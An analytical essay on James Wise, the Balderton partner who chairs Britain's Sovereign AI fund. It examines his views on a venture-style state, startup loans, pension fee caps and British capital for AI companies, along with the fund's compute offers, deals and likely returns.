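# James Wise on government, venture capital and building AI companies in Britain

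## Who James Wise is and what he wants the state to do

James Wise (born 1986) is a British venture capitalist. He is a partner at Balderton Capital, a London firm, and chairs Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund through which the British government buys shares in young AI companies. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, expecting most to return little and a few to return a great deal. Wise thinks the state should act more like a venture capitalist by seeking out promising companies, investing early, accepting losses and keeping a share of the gains. Many investors give governments similar advice, but Wise has had public money to try it since April 2026.

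Wise grew up in Manchester, the son of a mechanic. "Everyone I knew was self-employed in some way," he told Charlie Conchie of City A.M. in July 2024, in *Why London shouldn’t chase Silicon Valley in the global tech race*. He worked as a consultant at McKinsey and helped to launch one of Britain's first social venture funds, then joined Balderton in 2013 and became a partner in 2016, according to London Tech Week's biography, *James Wise*. The investments he led include Depop (an app for selling second-hand clothes), GoCardless (bank payments), Convergence (AI agents, software that carries out tasks for its user) and Prior Labs (an AI laboratory), according to Sifted's *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*. Etsy bought Depop, Mollie bought GoCardless, Salesforce bought Convergence, and SAP bought Prior Labs in May 2026. None of these buyers is British, which is relevant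 to discussions about keeping AI companies in Britain.

In April 2023 Wise joined the Industrial Development Advisory Board, a statutory body that advises on large applications for industrial support. His term ran to 16 April 2026, according to the board's *Membership* page. In November 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, named him chair of what became the Sovereign AI fund. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reported at the launch that he had stayed at Balderton. He therefore invests in AI startups for private clients while chairing a public fund that also invests in them.

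### How a venture fund works

Pension funds, endowments and similar institutions, called limited partners, supply a venture fund's capital, and the firm's own partners choose the companies. Balderton's fund was $300 million when Wise became a partner. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Scaling up* hearing (2024) that the firm raised $1.3 billion in 2024.

Wise mostly invests at Series A, the stage when a company has a working product and some evidence that people like it but has yet to prove that it can sell it widely. In a podcast interview, Podchaser's *James Wise* (2023), he said he meets perhaps a thousand founders a year and backs two or three. Balderton almost always takes a seat on the company's board. It takes no security, so it has no claim on the founder's house if the company fails. It also doesn't ask for its money back if the founder drops the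 original idea for another. Balderton waits an average of seven years for an exit, the sale or stock market listing through which investors turn their shares into cash. Wise told the Lords that he hopes for longer, because the companies Balderton holds longer have generally done better.

Most of these investments disappoint. Wise said in the podcast that a firm must be able to invest in thirty companies and believe that twenty-nine of them may fail. If a fund puts equal sums into all thirty and twenty-nine go to zero, the thirtieth has to grow thirtyfold to give the limited partners their money back, before fees. To treble their money it has to grow ninetyfold, and trebling over seven years is a return of about 17% a year. In real funds some of the twenty-nine will return something, but the result still depends on a few large successes. This is why Wise told the Lords that it was not much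 comfort that British venture funds had beaten the average American fund over five years, because the best American funds still did better and the outliers decide the result.

The arithmetic also explains much of what he says about government. Venture investors who back a company that fails lose only their stake, but if they pass over the thirtieth company, they lose everything the fund might have earned. Officials who hand out grants face almost the opposite incentives, because auditors and newspapers will ask about the companies that failed and nobody will ask about the ones the officials turned down.

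### *Start-Up Century* and the startup loan

Wise set out his wider politics in *Start-Up Century*, which Bloomsbury published in November 2023. He argues that firms are now going through what farms went through over the last hundred years and factories over the last few decades. For a long time, much else depended on people having a steady job with an employer, and he gave Podchaser the example of pensions. The state makes employers enrol their staff in a pension and in return offers employers schools, roads and a healthy workforce. It makes no such demand of the self-employed. Wise asked who the government strikes that bargain with if a fifth of the workforce are self-employed or in tiny businesses.

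He presents the shift as inevitable, "for both better and worse" in the words of a favourable review, Kellblog's *Startup Century*. In the better version, ordinary people own a meaningful part of what they produce, earn in proportion to its success, mostly direct their own work, and choose how to solve a problem and whom to solve it with. For the worse version, Wise draws on *Hired*, in which James Bloodworth concluded that new technology and ruthless business models had undermined sick pay, holidays and pensions that unions took generations to win. The book ends with a manifesto of sixteen policies, grouped under finding work, fair work and fulfilling work. Someone who doubts Wise's premise that firms will decline as farms did could still want the self-employed to have pensions.

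Conchie reported that Wise wants the state to offer eighteen-year-olds a £40,000 loan to found a company, as an alternative to a student loan. By 2026, according to the hosts' written summary of an interview, Anglofuturism's *James Wise*, the figure was £50,000 and the loan was to be "no-recourse", meaning that the lender cannot pursue the borrower personally if the company fails. In the hosts' account, Wise claims that half of all student loans are never fully repaid, so the state already provides high-risk capital and might as well offer the same money to someone who would rather start a business. He added that this "is venture capital, by the way."

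A no-recourse loan to a company is only partly comparable to a student loan. The taxpayer bears the loss in both cases, but a graduate who never fully repays a student loan has usually repaid some of it. The state collects a share of the graduate's earnings above a threshold each year and writes off the balance at the end. If a company with a no-recourse loan closes with nothing to sell, the state recovers nothing more.

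A bigger flaw in the comparison with venture capital is that a loan gives the state no share in a successful company's growth. Suppose the state makes thirty loans of £50,000, or £1.5 million in all, and only one company survives. That company repays its £50,000 with interest, and the taxpayer loses nearly all the rest, however large the company becomes. A 5% shareholding in the same company would cover all thirty loans once it was worth £30 million. Neither Conchie nor Anglofuturism mentions a shareholding for the state.

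The one-in-thirty figure is a weak guide here, because venture investors seek out companies that will become enormous or die, and an eighteen-year-old who borrows to start a plumbing business is doing something much safer. The losses would depend on who applied and whether anybody chose among them. Wise told Podchaser that venture capital is, and should be, hard to get, because few companies suit it. That is in tension with what he told Anglofuturism, by the hosts' account, which is that he wants risk capital available to anyone. The state could limit its losses by collecting from founders' later earnings, as it does with graduates, so that someone whose company fails and who then takes a well-paid job pays some of the loan back. That would protect the taxpayer quite well, but the loan would no longer be no-recourse, and the scheme is presumably meant to let people fail without a debt.

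### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The startup loan remains a proposal. The fund that Wise chairs came out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Keir Starmer's government commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology investor and government adviser, within days of winning the July 2024 election. Clifford made 50 recommendations, and the government replied to them on 13 January 2025 in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) response. The recommendations cover three areas: the foundations (data centres, data, skills and regulation), the use of AI across public services and the economy, and homegrown AI companies.

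The government agreed to most of this outright. It promised, for example, to expand publicly owned compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, at least twentyfold by 2030. But it only "partially" agreed to a proposal for a copyright-cleared training set of British media. The aim under the third heading was for Britain to be an "AI maker". Starmer wrote in the foreword that some countries will make AI breakthroughs and export them, while others will have to buy them.

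To that end the government promised a new "function" for "supporting national champions at the frontier of AI". The response gives four examples of how it might help a company: access to compute, access to public data sets, help in moving talented people to Britain, and introductions to the national security services. Buying shares is not among them. In November 2025 BusinessCloud reported that Wise would chair a Sovereign AI Unit with almost £500 million behind it. The government's one-year update in January 2026 confirmed up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI companies, as TechRound noted when the unit launched that April. By then the unit was a venture fund, and Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* page offered founders investment on market terms alongside compute and visas. Fifteen months after promising to partner with companies, the government was offering to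 buy stakes in them, which is much closer to what Wise had been asking for.

### What he thinks AI will do

In the UK government's press release for the launch, Wise said that AI could be transformational for Britain's wealth and security. In 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, he told Podchaser that the real risk was early regulation that would shut out everyone except the largest companies, not "the Terminator turning up next week". If legislators had written rules for the internet in 1997, he said, people would still be using Internet Explorer.

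He also rejects a pause in AI development. Fleetwood (2026), in *Why I'm all in on a UK sovereign inference stack*, quotes him on what AI sovereignty should mean. The term refers to a country's ability to keep using and benefiting from AI without another state or company being able to cut it off. Wise writes that some people take it to mean that countries should join in pausing development, and others that each country should own every part of the technology. He calls both options "technologically untenable, and economic and cultural dead-ends".

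The campaigners he has in mind would say that he is thinking of the wrong kind of pause. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* asks for an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems, until there is clear consensus that companies can build them and governments can govern them safely. The group does not want Britain to stop alone, and it would exempt narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, by a former Defence Secretary, goes further and argues that Britain's AI sovereignty itself depends on a ban on superintelligence. Whether such an agreement is "untenable" depends largely on whether states could enforce it. Wise's own account of the industry gives the other side some support. According to Anglofuturism, he stresses how few places can make the machines and materials behind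 advanced chips, and a supply chain that narrow is easier to police than most. His scepticism is better supported by the difficulty of getting the United States and China to agree to police it.

According to the same summary, Wise complained that the people who build AI models are bad at describing a good future and too "obsessed with the dystopian". When one of the hosts asked what would happen if machines took over all cognitive and manual work, Wise called this an extremist argument. He replied that the tractor once did the work of fifty men and a calculator already beats anyone at maths, yet the countries that handled such changes well made unprecedented gains.

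This is fair enough as history, but the machines in that history each did one thing. Farm workers displaced by the tractor could move to factories and offices, because a tractor cannot run a lathe or keep accounts. Horses had no other work to move to, and their numbers collapsed. People were protected by a supply of other tasks that the machine could not do, and the AI of 2026 threatens that supply in a way that a calculator never did. A single general-purpose model writes software, drafts contracts and works through mathematics, and an employer who thinks of a new task for displaced staff can try the same model on it that afternoon. Wise's own trade provides examples of this range. Convergence built agents for office work, Balderton backed Wayve, whose software drives cars, and the fund he chairs tells founders that AI can reduce years of laboratory iteration to weeks of computation.

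This does not show that all work will disappear. Some customers will want a person, some laws will require one, and robots take time and money to build. But the tractor example gives no reason to call the possibility extreme. It also matters for Wise's programme, because he proposes entrepreneurship as the answer once automation has cut jobs at big employers, and most small companies also make their money by selling somebody's skilled work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, a £50,000 loan will help a young founder less than Wise hopes. A public shareholding in AI companies would then matter more, so the scenario he dismisses is arguably the strongest argument for his own fund.

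He expects Britain to feel the benefit of AI most clearly in healthcare. He told Anglofuturism that most of medicine has consisted of "getting better at guessing", and that AI now offers far better prediction, down to matching a drug to one patient's cancer. He compared keeping AI out of the NHS to throwing out the calculators and the blood tests. Little of this conflicts with PauseAI's position, at least for narrow medical tools, but the disagreement is sharper if the best medical systems turn out to be the general-purpose models that campaigners want to stop.

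### "More of a venture mindset"

Wise made his central complaint about the state before he helped run a fund for it. On 29 October 2024, the day before the Budget, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its public hearings on the growth of British AI and creative technology companies. Wise gave evidence alongside Erin Platts of HSBC Innovation Banking, Michael Holmes of the innovation hub Scale Space, and Alex Kendall, the founder of Wayve. When Lord Knight asked what else government should be doing, Wise praised the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious science, for going out to look for opportunities. He said the rest of the state had been "incredibly reactive", announcing what it wants, making people fill in forms and jump through hoops, and then paying. He wanted "more of a venture mindset".

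He had used the same word of his own industry a year earlier. European venture capital in 2010 was "a pretty reactive affair", he told Podchaser; the partners sat in an office in Mayfair and people turned up with ideas. Now investors have to hunt. He had seen the older habit at first hand on the Industrial Development Advisory Board, where big companies applied for support and startups mostly did not know that it existed. Kendall's evidence to the Lords backed him up. He called the grants of Innovate UK, the state's agency for business innovation, largely random in where they landed, and said that they often went to projects chosen for political reasons. (Balderton was an early investor in Wayve, so the two were not strangers comparing notes.)

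The lesson is hard to apply to the state because venture firms went out to find founders under pressure from competition. Those that waited lost the best founders to rivals, and no rival is going to take Innovate UK's business. The forms also have a purpose. Holmes complained to the Lords about the paperwork for tax incentives such as research credits, but accepted that it was there to prevent fraud and improper claims, and suggested a better balance. Grant forms presumably serve some of the same purpose. If grants already go to politically convenient projects, as Kendall complained, letting officials approach whichever companies they like gives them more room to favour such projects. Limited partners who dislike a firm's choices can stay out of its next fund, but taxpayers have no such option, so a state that gives up some of the forms needs another check on whom it picks.

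## Getting British capital to growing AI companies

Wise told the Communications and Digital Committee in October 2024 that Britain's venture-backed AI companies would raise about 10% of what their private American counterparts raised that year, and that this was a good year for Britain. The "valley of death" is investors' term for the stage at which a young company runs short of money and struggles to raise more. Wise said the phrase meant Series A when he first heard it, and he saw it as progress that by 2024 people were using it for $100 million growth rounds.

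Wise was less positive about where the money comes from. Balderton is based in London, but the "vast majority" of its capital comes from abroad, so he thought most of the gains from European venture funds probably went to "Canadian firemen and German librarians". Erin Platts of HSBC Innovation Banking told the same hearing that British tech companies had raised about $12.4 billion so far that year, over 70% of it from abroad and 42% from the United States alone.

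So growing companies had too little money, and too little of it was British. The shortage of money has eased since then, at least for AI companies. *Start-ups raise record $17bn but British money misses the party* (Young, 2026) reported that British startups raised $17 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and that $12.6 billion of it went to AI companies. AI companies also raised 19 of the 28 rounds of $100 million or more, including all four above $1 billion.

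Venture funding has grown faster in other countries, though. *UK Venture Capital Funding Rises By 65% Year Over Year* (Alois, 2026) reports that global venture funding rose 124% in the first ten months of 2026 against Britain's 65%, so Britain's share fell by about a quarter. According to Anglofuturism, Wise pointed to a single $65 billion round by Anthropic, the American AI company, and said that no institution in Britain could invest that much. The round was nearly four times what all British startups together raised in those six months.

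The foreign share has barely moved. According to Business Quarter's *Foreign investors put nearly £10bn into UK growth companies* (2026), overseas investors contributed nearly £10 billion of the £14.4 billion total in the first half of 2026, or nearly 70%, though the data differ from those Platts used. Young reported that domestic investors took part in only 16% of large rounds.

Founders may not mind where their capital comes from. Alex Kendall of Wayve told the Lords that he was "a little more ambivalent" about it, and that he had never seen a foreign investor worry about investing in Britain. The blogger guywj, in *Restoring The Power Law*, says it is "heavily debated" whether there is a capital gap, and would fill any gap by attracting more American venture firms to London, so that founders have less reason to move to California. Wise himself welcomes foreign money in later rounds, because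 it raises the value of stakes that British funds bought early. In 2024 he warned Conchie that a higher tax on carried interest, the venture firm's share of a fund's gains, would drive that money away. He would have paid the tax himself. His case for more British capital therefore rests largely on the benefit to savers, since a good AI company will probably find its $100 million somewhere, but British pensions will gain little if the money comes from abroad.

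### The fee cap and the miners' pension fund

In the Anglofuturism hosts' summary, Wise's explanation starts with British pension funds leaving the stock market. He blames a well-meaning cap on fees. A venture firm may spend ten years on a company's board helping to build it, but the cap treats that work the same as a hedge fund pressing a button to buy a share. Pension schemes therefore avoid venture funds, the funds raise their money abroad, and Britain "feeds promising companies to the US". In a debate recorded in Hansard's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025), Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords inquiry, said that pension funds supply 10% of Britain's venture capital and more than 70% of America's.

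Wise gives an example from his own firm. A coal miners' pension fund and a supermarket workers' pension fund put 1% or 2% into one of his early funds as a last investment before winding down. The fund held Revolut, GoCardless and Depop, and it left the pension funds' members thousands of pounds better off, perhaps tens of thousands. Since then, Canadians, Danes and Americans have shared in the gains from Britain's successful companies, but very few Britons have.

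The example supports investing in venture capital, but it is weak evidence about the cap. The cap covers the default funds of defined contribution schemes, in which each saver builds up a pot and nobody promises a particular pension. A miners' fund on its way to closing was presumably the older kind, which promises a pension based on salary and isn't subject to the cap. The older schemes began moving out of shares, mostly into bonds, long before the cap arrived in 2015, because they were closing to new members and needed dependable income to pay pensions. At most, the cap explains why the newer schemes have not replaced them as shareholders.

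### What the cap allows

The cap is 0.75% of a saver's pot a year, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *DC schemes new regulations introduce illiquid investment disclosure requirements*. A venture firm typically charges 2% a year and takes 20% of the gains, as The Entrepreneurs Network's *Should workplace pensions fund entrepreneurs?* explains. Since 6 April 2023 trustees have been able to leave "specified performance-based fees" out of the calculation, so the 20% can fall outside the cap, though the 2% still counts towards it. Trustees must also be satisfied that the exemption serves members. Mayer Brown's *DWP response to consultation on broadening DC investment opportunities* (2023) notes that the government expects higher fees only if members' returns after fees are also higher.

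Suppose a pension scheme has £1 billion and puts 1%, or £10 million, into a venture fund. If the fund returns three times the money after fees, the scheme gains £20 million, or 2% of its original assets. If the fund returns half the money, the scheme loses £5 million, or 0.5%. A saver with £50,000 in the scheme gains £1,000 in the first case and loses £250 in the second. Both sums are small, which makes the miners' story look exceptional. Someone with 2% of a £50,000 pension in Wise's fund would gain £10,000 only if the fund returned eleven times the money.

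Suppose the same scheme puts 5%, or £50 million, into venture funds that charge 2% a year. The annual fee is £1 million, or 0.1% of the scheme's total assets. If members paid 0.4% before, they would now pay about 0.5%, still well under the cap.

Before 2023, the venture firms' share of gains was much harder to fit under the cap. If the £50 million tripled, their 20% of the £100 million gain would be £20 million. If all of that had fallen due in one year, it would have equalled 2% of the scheme's original assets, nearly three times the cap, so trustees had good reason to fear such a bill. Wise's complaint applies much more to the old rules than to the present ones.

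*Unlocking Pension Investment in Venture*, by the law firm Travers Smith, describes a different obstacle, which is that schemes compete on very low fees, often below the legal cap. For a scheme that charges 0.4%, an extra 0.1% is a price rise of a quarter. A rival that stays out of venture can undercut it at once, while any gains take years to appear. Abolishing the cap would not change that. The Pension Schemes Act 2026 may do more, because it sets up a "value for money" framework that compares schemes on investment performance as well as charges. But Osborne Clarke's *DC* points out that these provisions are mostly powers to make regulations, so their effect depends on later rules.

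Venture funds also tie money up for years. Wise told the Lords that the Long-Term Asset Fund, the favoured vehicle for pension schemes that want to mix assets they can sell quickly with assets they can't, was not suitable for venture capital.

### Whether savers would gain

Even if schemes could invest freely, the returns might not compensate savers for the risk and the fees. The favourable evidence comes from the industry's trade body, UK Private Capital. Its *Venture Capital in the UK* (2026) reports that British-managed venture funds returned 13.3% a year over the ten years to the end of 2024 and 12.0% over five, while the FTSE All-Share index returned 6.2% and 4.8%. (Elsewhere it gives 5.3% for the index over ten years.) At 13.3% and 6.2% a year, £10 million would grow over ten years to about £35 million in venture funds and £18 million in the index.

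The comparison makes venture capital look better than it should. Fund returns rest partly on estimates of what unsold companies are worth, and the trade body itself warns of differences in risk, valuation and how easily investors can sell. The FTSE is also a weak benchmark, because default pension funds mostly hold shares from around the world, many of them in American technology companies, and those did far better than British shares over the decade. A saver in such a fund already owns part of the American boom, cheaply, and can sell any day.

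Returns also vary between funds. Wise conceded that the best funds are often still American. A pension scheme that can't get into them will earn something closer to a typical fund's return, after paying full fees. Fulcrum Asset Management's *The missing UK unicorns* reports that the well-known venture firms have little room for new investors, and that many funds' share of the gains rises to 25% or even 30%. The average fund, at about £100 million to £200 million, is too small for many pension schemes.

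The government's reforms will make that mismatch worse in one respect. They push schemes to merge until each main default fund has at least £25 billion, and 1% of that is £250 million, more than the total size of an average venture fund. A merged scheme can afford specialist staff to choose investments, which Platts thought British pension funds lacked. But it will also have to spread its money over many venture funds, including mediocre ones, or favour the few large firms. Balderton is one of those, so Wise's firm stands to gain from the change he recommends. British Patient Capital, a state-owned investor, has already committed $90 million to two Balderton funds, according to the British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital announces total $90m commitment*.

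None of this makes a 1% allocation reckless, as the illustrative scheme shows. It does weaken the argument for making schemes invest.

### What has changed since 2024

Wise, whose firm had backed the government's Mansion House pension reforms, told the Lords that at the current pace it would take over a decade for money from defined contribution pensions to significantly affect venture capital. That would be after 2034. Platts thought even 2030 would be too late, because she expected the opportunity in AI to last two or three years.

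Under the Mansion House Compact of 2023, eleven large pension providers promised to put at least 5% of their default funds into unlisted shares by 2030. Seventeen providers made a larger promise under the Mansion House Accord of 2025, to put 10% into private markets by 2030, half of it in Britain. The minister, Jones (2025), wrote in *Letter to Baroness Stowell* that the seventeen manage about 90% of active savers' pensions. But private markets include infrastructure, property and private loans as well as company shares, so a provider could keep its promise under the Accord without investing in any startups.

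Parliament then passed the Pension Schemes Act, which became law on 29 April 2026 and lets ministers impose investment targets if the voluntary promises fail. The Lords resisted and won tight limits on this power. Stapleton reported in *Parliament agrees Pension Schemes Bill paving way for Royal Assent* that ministers can direct at most 10% of a default fund, with up to 5% in British assets. They can't use the power before 2028, and they lose it in 2032 if they haven't used it. According to IPE, schemes are exempt where a forced allocation would cause members material financial harm. Stowell wanted faster reform but said she was "very nervous about mandating". Her concern is reasonable, because a scheme that must invest by a deadline is badly placed to negotiate fees.

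Little money has moved so far. UK Private Capital cites February 2025 figures showing that default funds held 0.6% of their assets in unlisted shares, £11 billion short of the Compact's 5% target. In April and May 2026 it surveyed 83 venture and growth firms and could identify only two legally binding commitments to venture funds in line with the Compact. Six firms reported active negotiations. The trade body's members want this money, so they have an interest in calling progress slow, but two commitments in almost three years is still slow. Wise's forecast has held up well so far, though it will prove too gloomy if the providers meet their 2030 targets, which they have three or four years left to do.

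### The stock market and mergers

Venture funds also need exits, and many people in British finance worry that the best companies now list in New York. Wise worried less than most in 2024. He told the Lords that over five years companies on the Nasdaq, the American exchange that many technology companies use, were not valued markedly higher than those in London. Fewer analysts cover London's companies, so fewer investors trade the shares and good companies list elsewhere, which leaves analysts with even less to cover. He thought this was a real difficulty for companies that earn nearly all their money in pounds, such as some in healthcare and defence, but not a great problem for many others. He said that Manchester's former stock exchange is "now just a beautiful building". He had told Conchie that Britain shouldn't try to turn the London exchange into Europe's Nasdaq.

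The Manchester comparison is weak because the brokers, lawyers and taxes stayed in Britain when trading moved from Manchester to London, and they would not if it moved to New York. Wise seems to have become more worried since. Anglofuturism's 2026 summary includes a "faltering" London exchange among the reasons Britain's best companies list abroad. Ministers say in an answer on Parallel Parliament that they have already made listing easier, and that AIM, London's market for smaller companies, accounted for over half the capital raised on European growth markets in the past ten years.

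The other main exit is a sale, and Wise has criticised how the Competition and Markets Authority reviews mergers. He praised it to the Lords for communicating better than ever, but said it was "just as harsh, if not harsher" when one British company buys another as when a foreign company buys a British one. Many companies can match their international rivals only by buying other companies, so blocking small takeovers forces them to stay small. He did not name any merger that the authority had blocked.

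The pattern he describes makes sense because the authority's job is to protect competition in Britain. A merger between two British companies that sell the same software to British hospitals leaves the hospitals with one fewer supplier, while a takeover by a foreign company with no British customers does not. Wise's argument is much stronger where the market is global. If two small British developers of AI models merged, they would still compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so their customers would lose very little. A regulator could accept his point for companies like these without being lenient towards local monopolies. Venture investors would also benefit, since every British company free to make acquisitions is another possible buyer for their shares.

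### The Lords committee's conclusions

The Communications and Digital Committee agreed with Wise about capital when it reported in February 2025. Its report, *UK risks becoming an ‘incubator economy’ if we don’t take action* (2025), warned that Britain was becoming a place where startups develop new products and then sell out or move abroad, leaving other countries with the economic benefit. The committee asked the government to speed up its financial reforms so that British institutions would invest more. In the June debate Stowell called the shortage of capital for growing companies the most important barrier, and called the government's response to the report "thin".

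The committee was much more sceptical of the state's own efforts. It found a "spaghetti" of tax credits, funds and incentives so complicated that companies were hiring consultants to navigate it. It told the government to "do better by doing less" by merging existing schemes and avoiding new ones. Four months later ministers announced the Sovereign AI Unit. Stowell told the Lords that, even before considering the new unit, she already feared another government service would add to the confusion. She asked the minister whether the unit's partnership with the British Business Bank would help Britain's AI companies.

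## Running a state venture fund for AI

The partnership that Stowell asked about has since produced deals. The Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank have both backed Ineffable Intelligence, an AI laboratory, and Fractile, a chip designer. The official figures for how much money the fund has and how much it puts into each company have both changed.

The fund launched on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. On 24 October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £60 million, and Koopman (2026) reported the same figure in *Budget 2026* on Budget day. A month later the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) gave the Budget's addition as £140 million. The fund's total is therefore either £560 million or £640 million. The larger figure may include money that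 the smaller one left out.

It is also unclear how much of the £500 million the fund can spend on shares. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, mentioned a £282 million offer to support startups' research and development but didn't specify whether it came out of that total. If it did, only £218 million was left for investment.

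On 17 April, Sovereign AI's *Building Britain's AI Future* offered investments of £1 million to £20 million. By May, the fund's strategy, Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), had a ceiling of £10 million. Wraight's *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026) reported that the government still gave £1 million to £10 million as the typical range in November. The fund pays market prices and invests alongside private investors. It will consider companies at any stage from before their first product to growth rounds, but prefers early ones. It has five priority sectors: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and trust and safety. The Budget added a sixth, covering robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing.

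Ministers leave the choice of companies to British Technology Investments, the government-owned company that makes the investments, and an independent committee takes "the vast majority" of decisions on its board's behalf, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). The board may decide exceptional cases itself. The question also covered the role of the fund's chair in approving investments, but the answer did not mention him. In the Anglofuturism hosts' summary, taxpayers take the losses and keep the gains, which puts them in the position of a private fund's limited partners.

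### Compute and visas

The fund offers each startup up to 1 million free GPU hours, enough to run 1,000 specialised chips for about six weeks. By May it had allocated more than 3 million hours to six companies, including Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases, and Cosine, which builds coding agents for defence. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) estimated that these hours were worth £14 million, or a little under £5 each. A million hours is therefore worth nearly £5 million, about as much as a typical cheque, and the company gives up no shares in return.

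Instead, the state has a right of first refusal on future investments in some of these companies. Such a right normally lets its holder buy shares on the terms another investor has offered. The government presents this as a way for the public to share in the value its compute creates, but if free compute doubles a company's value, the existing shareholders get that gain and the state has to buy at the higher price. An option to buy later at today's price would give taxpayers a much better return on the compute.

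Wise was arguing that Britain lacked compute long before he had a fund through which to allocate it. In 2024 he told the Communications and Digital Committee that Elon Musk's xAI had built a leading AI data centre in 19 days, and guessed that the same project would take many years in Britain. He also described an Oxford flood researcher waiting in a queue for compute. The fund does not necessarily shorten that queue, because the hours it gives startups come from public machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which academic researchers also use. Until Britain builds more capacity, giving startups time on these machines may leave less for researchers.

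Companies that receive investment also get visa decisions within a working day, and the first ten visas for research staff are free. How much this helps depends on the company. Michael Holmes told the Lords that visas and their paperwork were a recurring problem for the small firms at Scale Space, but Alex Kendall said that immigration had been "quite frictionless" for Wayve. Kendall's difficulty was matching American pay, which faster visas don't address. Wayve had long been too big to use the tax-favoured share options with which British startups attract staff.

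### A deal in four days

At the launch Wise gave an example of how quickly the fund could move. It had heard the week before that a company, which he did not name, was raising money. His team met the founders on Monday, did due diligence (the checks an investor makes before buying) on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and took the founders out to celebrate on Thursday. He called this "a speed that Craig David would blush at" in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, referring to a song about a romance that takes a week.

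He told the story to answer venture capitalists who expected the fund to be slow and bureaucratic. Speed matters because founders with several offers close their rounds in days. A state fund that needs three months will mostly see companies that nobody else wanted, and will lose money however carefully it reviews applications. The committee has delegated authority to avoid this.

One day is still very little time to check a company's technology, contracts and ownership of its inventions. Venture firms often make an offer first and finish the legal checks afterwards, and perhaps the fund did the same. If another investor has already agreed to lead the round, a follower can also rely on some of the leader's work. But then the state is largely relying on the leader's judgement, and the fund's own experts add less.

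### What the fund has bought

The fund had announced at least seven investments by the end of November 2026. Olix was the fifth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). Fractile and Agon followed.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | Business | Size of the whole round, where officially given | Public co-investor named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
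| April | Callosum | Software that makes different AI chips work together | Not given | None |
| April | Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from its own experience | Not given | British Business Bank |
| May | Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing medicines | Not given | None |
| July | CuspAI | AI for designing materials | $450 million | None |
| July | Olix | AI chips | "Nine-figure" | None |
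| November | Fractile | AI chips | Over £500 million | British Business Bank |
| November | Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing military AI | $70 million | National Security Strategic Investment Fund |

The government has not disclosed how much it invested in any of these deals. Like most venture funds, it treats the figures as commercially sensitive, as the UK government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* explained in May. But private funds normally tell their limited partners how much they invested in each company, and here the limited partners are the public. The figures also won't stay secret for long, because companies registered in Britain have to file their share issues and list their shareholders.

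The missing figure matters most for Fractile. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) valued the company at over £5 billion, so a £10 million cheque would buy at most 0.2% of it. The same cheque would buy about 3% of Agon. Before the announcement, Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* relayed a Telegraph report that the fund was putting in "hundreds of millions". Even £200 million would be twenty times the published ceiling and 40% of the original fund. The government has not confirmed the report, which may have confused the fund's share with the whole round. If the report is right, the fund invests very differently from how its website describes.

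The investments on the list also look later-stage and larger than the stated strategy implied. Tech.eu reported at the launch that the fund would usually invest at seed stage (a company's first substantial round) and Series A. But CuspAI was raising a Series B and Fractile a Series C, and Olix had raised $220 million earlier in the year, as Sovereign AI (2026) noted when announcing the investment. Trust and safety is one of the five original priorities, but none of the seven is mainly a safety company. Agon comes closest because its simulations can test whether a military system still behaves as intended when an enemy jams its communications.

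### Fifty cheques

Whether the fund makes or loses money could depend on a single company. Suppose it invests £5 million in each of 50 companies, £250 million in all, and keeps the rest to buy more shares in those that do well. Leaving aside those later purchases, suppose 30 companies return nothing, 15 return their cost (£75 million), four return five times their cost (£100 million) and one returns 40 times its cost (£200 million). The total is £375 million, or 1.5 times the amount invested. If the most successful company had returned nothing, the total would have been £175 million, or 0.7 times the amount invested.

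A return of 1.5 times over ten years is about 4% a year before the fund's running costs, which is less than the FTSE All-Share returned over the decade to 2024. Even with this lucky outcome, the fund would do worse than ordinary shares, so it would need another justification, such as jobs, tax revenue or security.

Luck has a large effect on the result. Suppose each company the fund chooses has a 1 in 50 chance of being the large success. The chance that all fifty miss is then 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The chance of two or more such successes is about 26%, and with two the fund would return about 2.3 times its money. So a fund could lose money, or more than double it, with the same skill in choosing companies.

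The result also arrives slowly. Kendall told the Lords that a company like his often needs more than ten years. He founded Wayve in 2017, and by late 2024, after raising over $1 billion, it had yet to ship a product. Failures tend to come sooner, because a startup with no customers and no new investors runs out of cash within a few years. A parliamentary inquiry in 2030 might therefore find a dozen failed companies and no exits, whether the fund was on its way to returning 1.5 times its money or 0.7 times. Ministers also shouldn't celebrate if a new funding round values Olix at twice what the fund paid, because the fund can't spend that gain until it sells the shares.

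Large multiples are harder to earn in late rounds. For an investment in Fractile at a £5 billion valuation to return forty times its cost, the company would have to be worth at least £200 billion, and more if it issued new shares. Fractile may well be a safer investment than a startup with three employees, but it is a poor candidate for the one success that pays for thirty failures. If the fund keeps buying at these valuations, it should expect fewer total losses and smaller gains.

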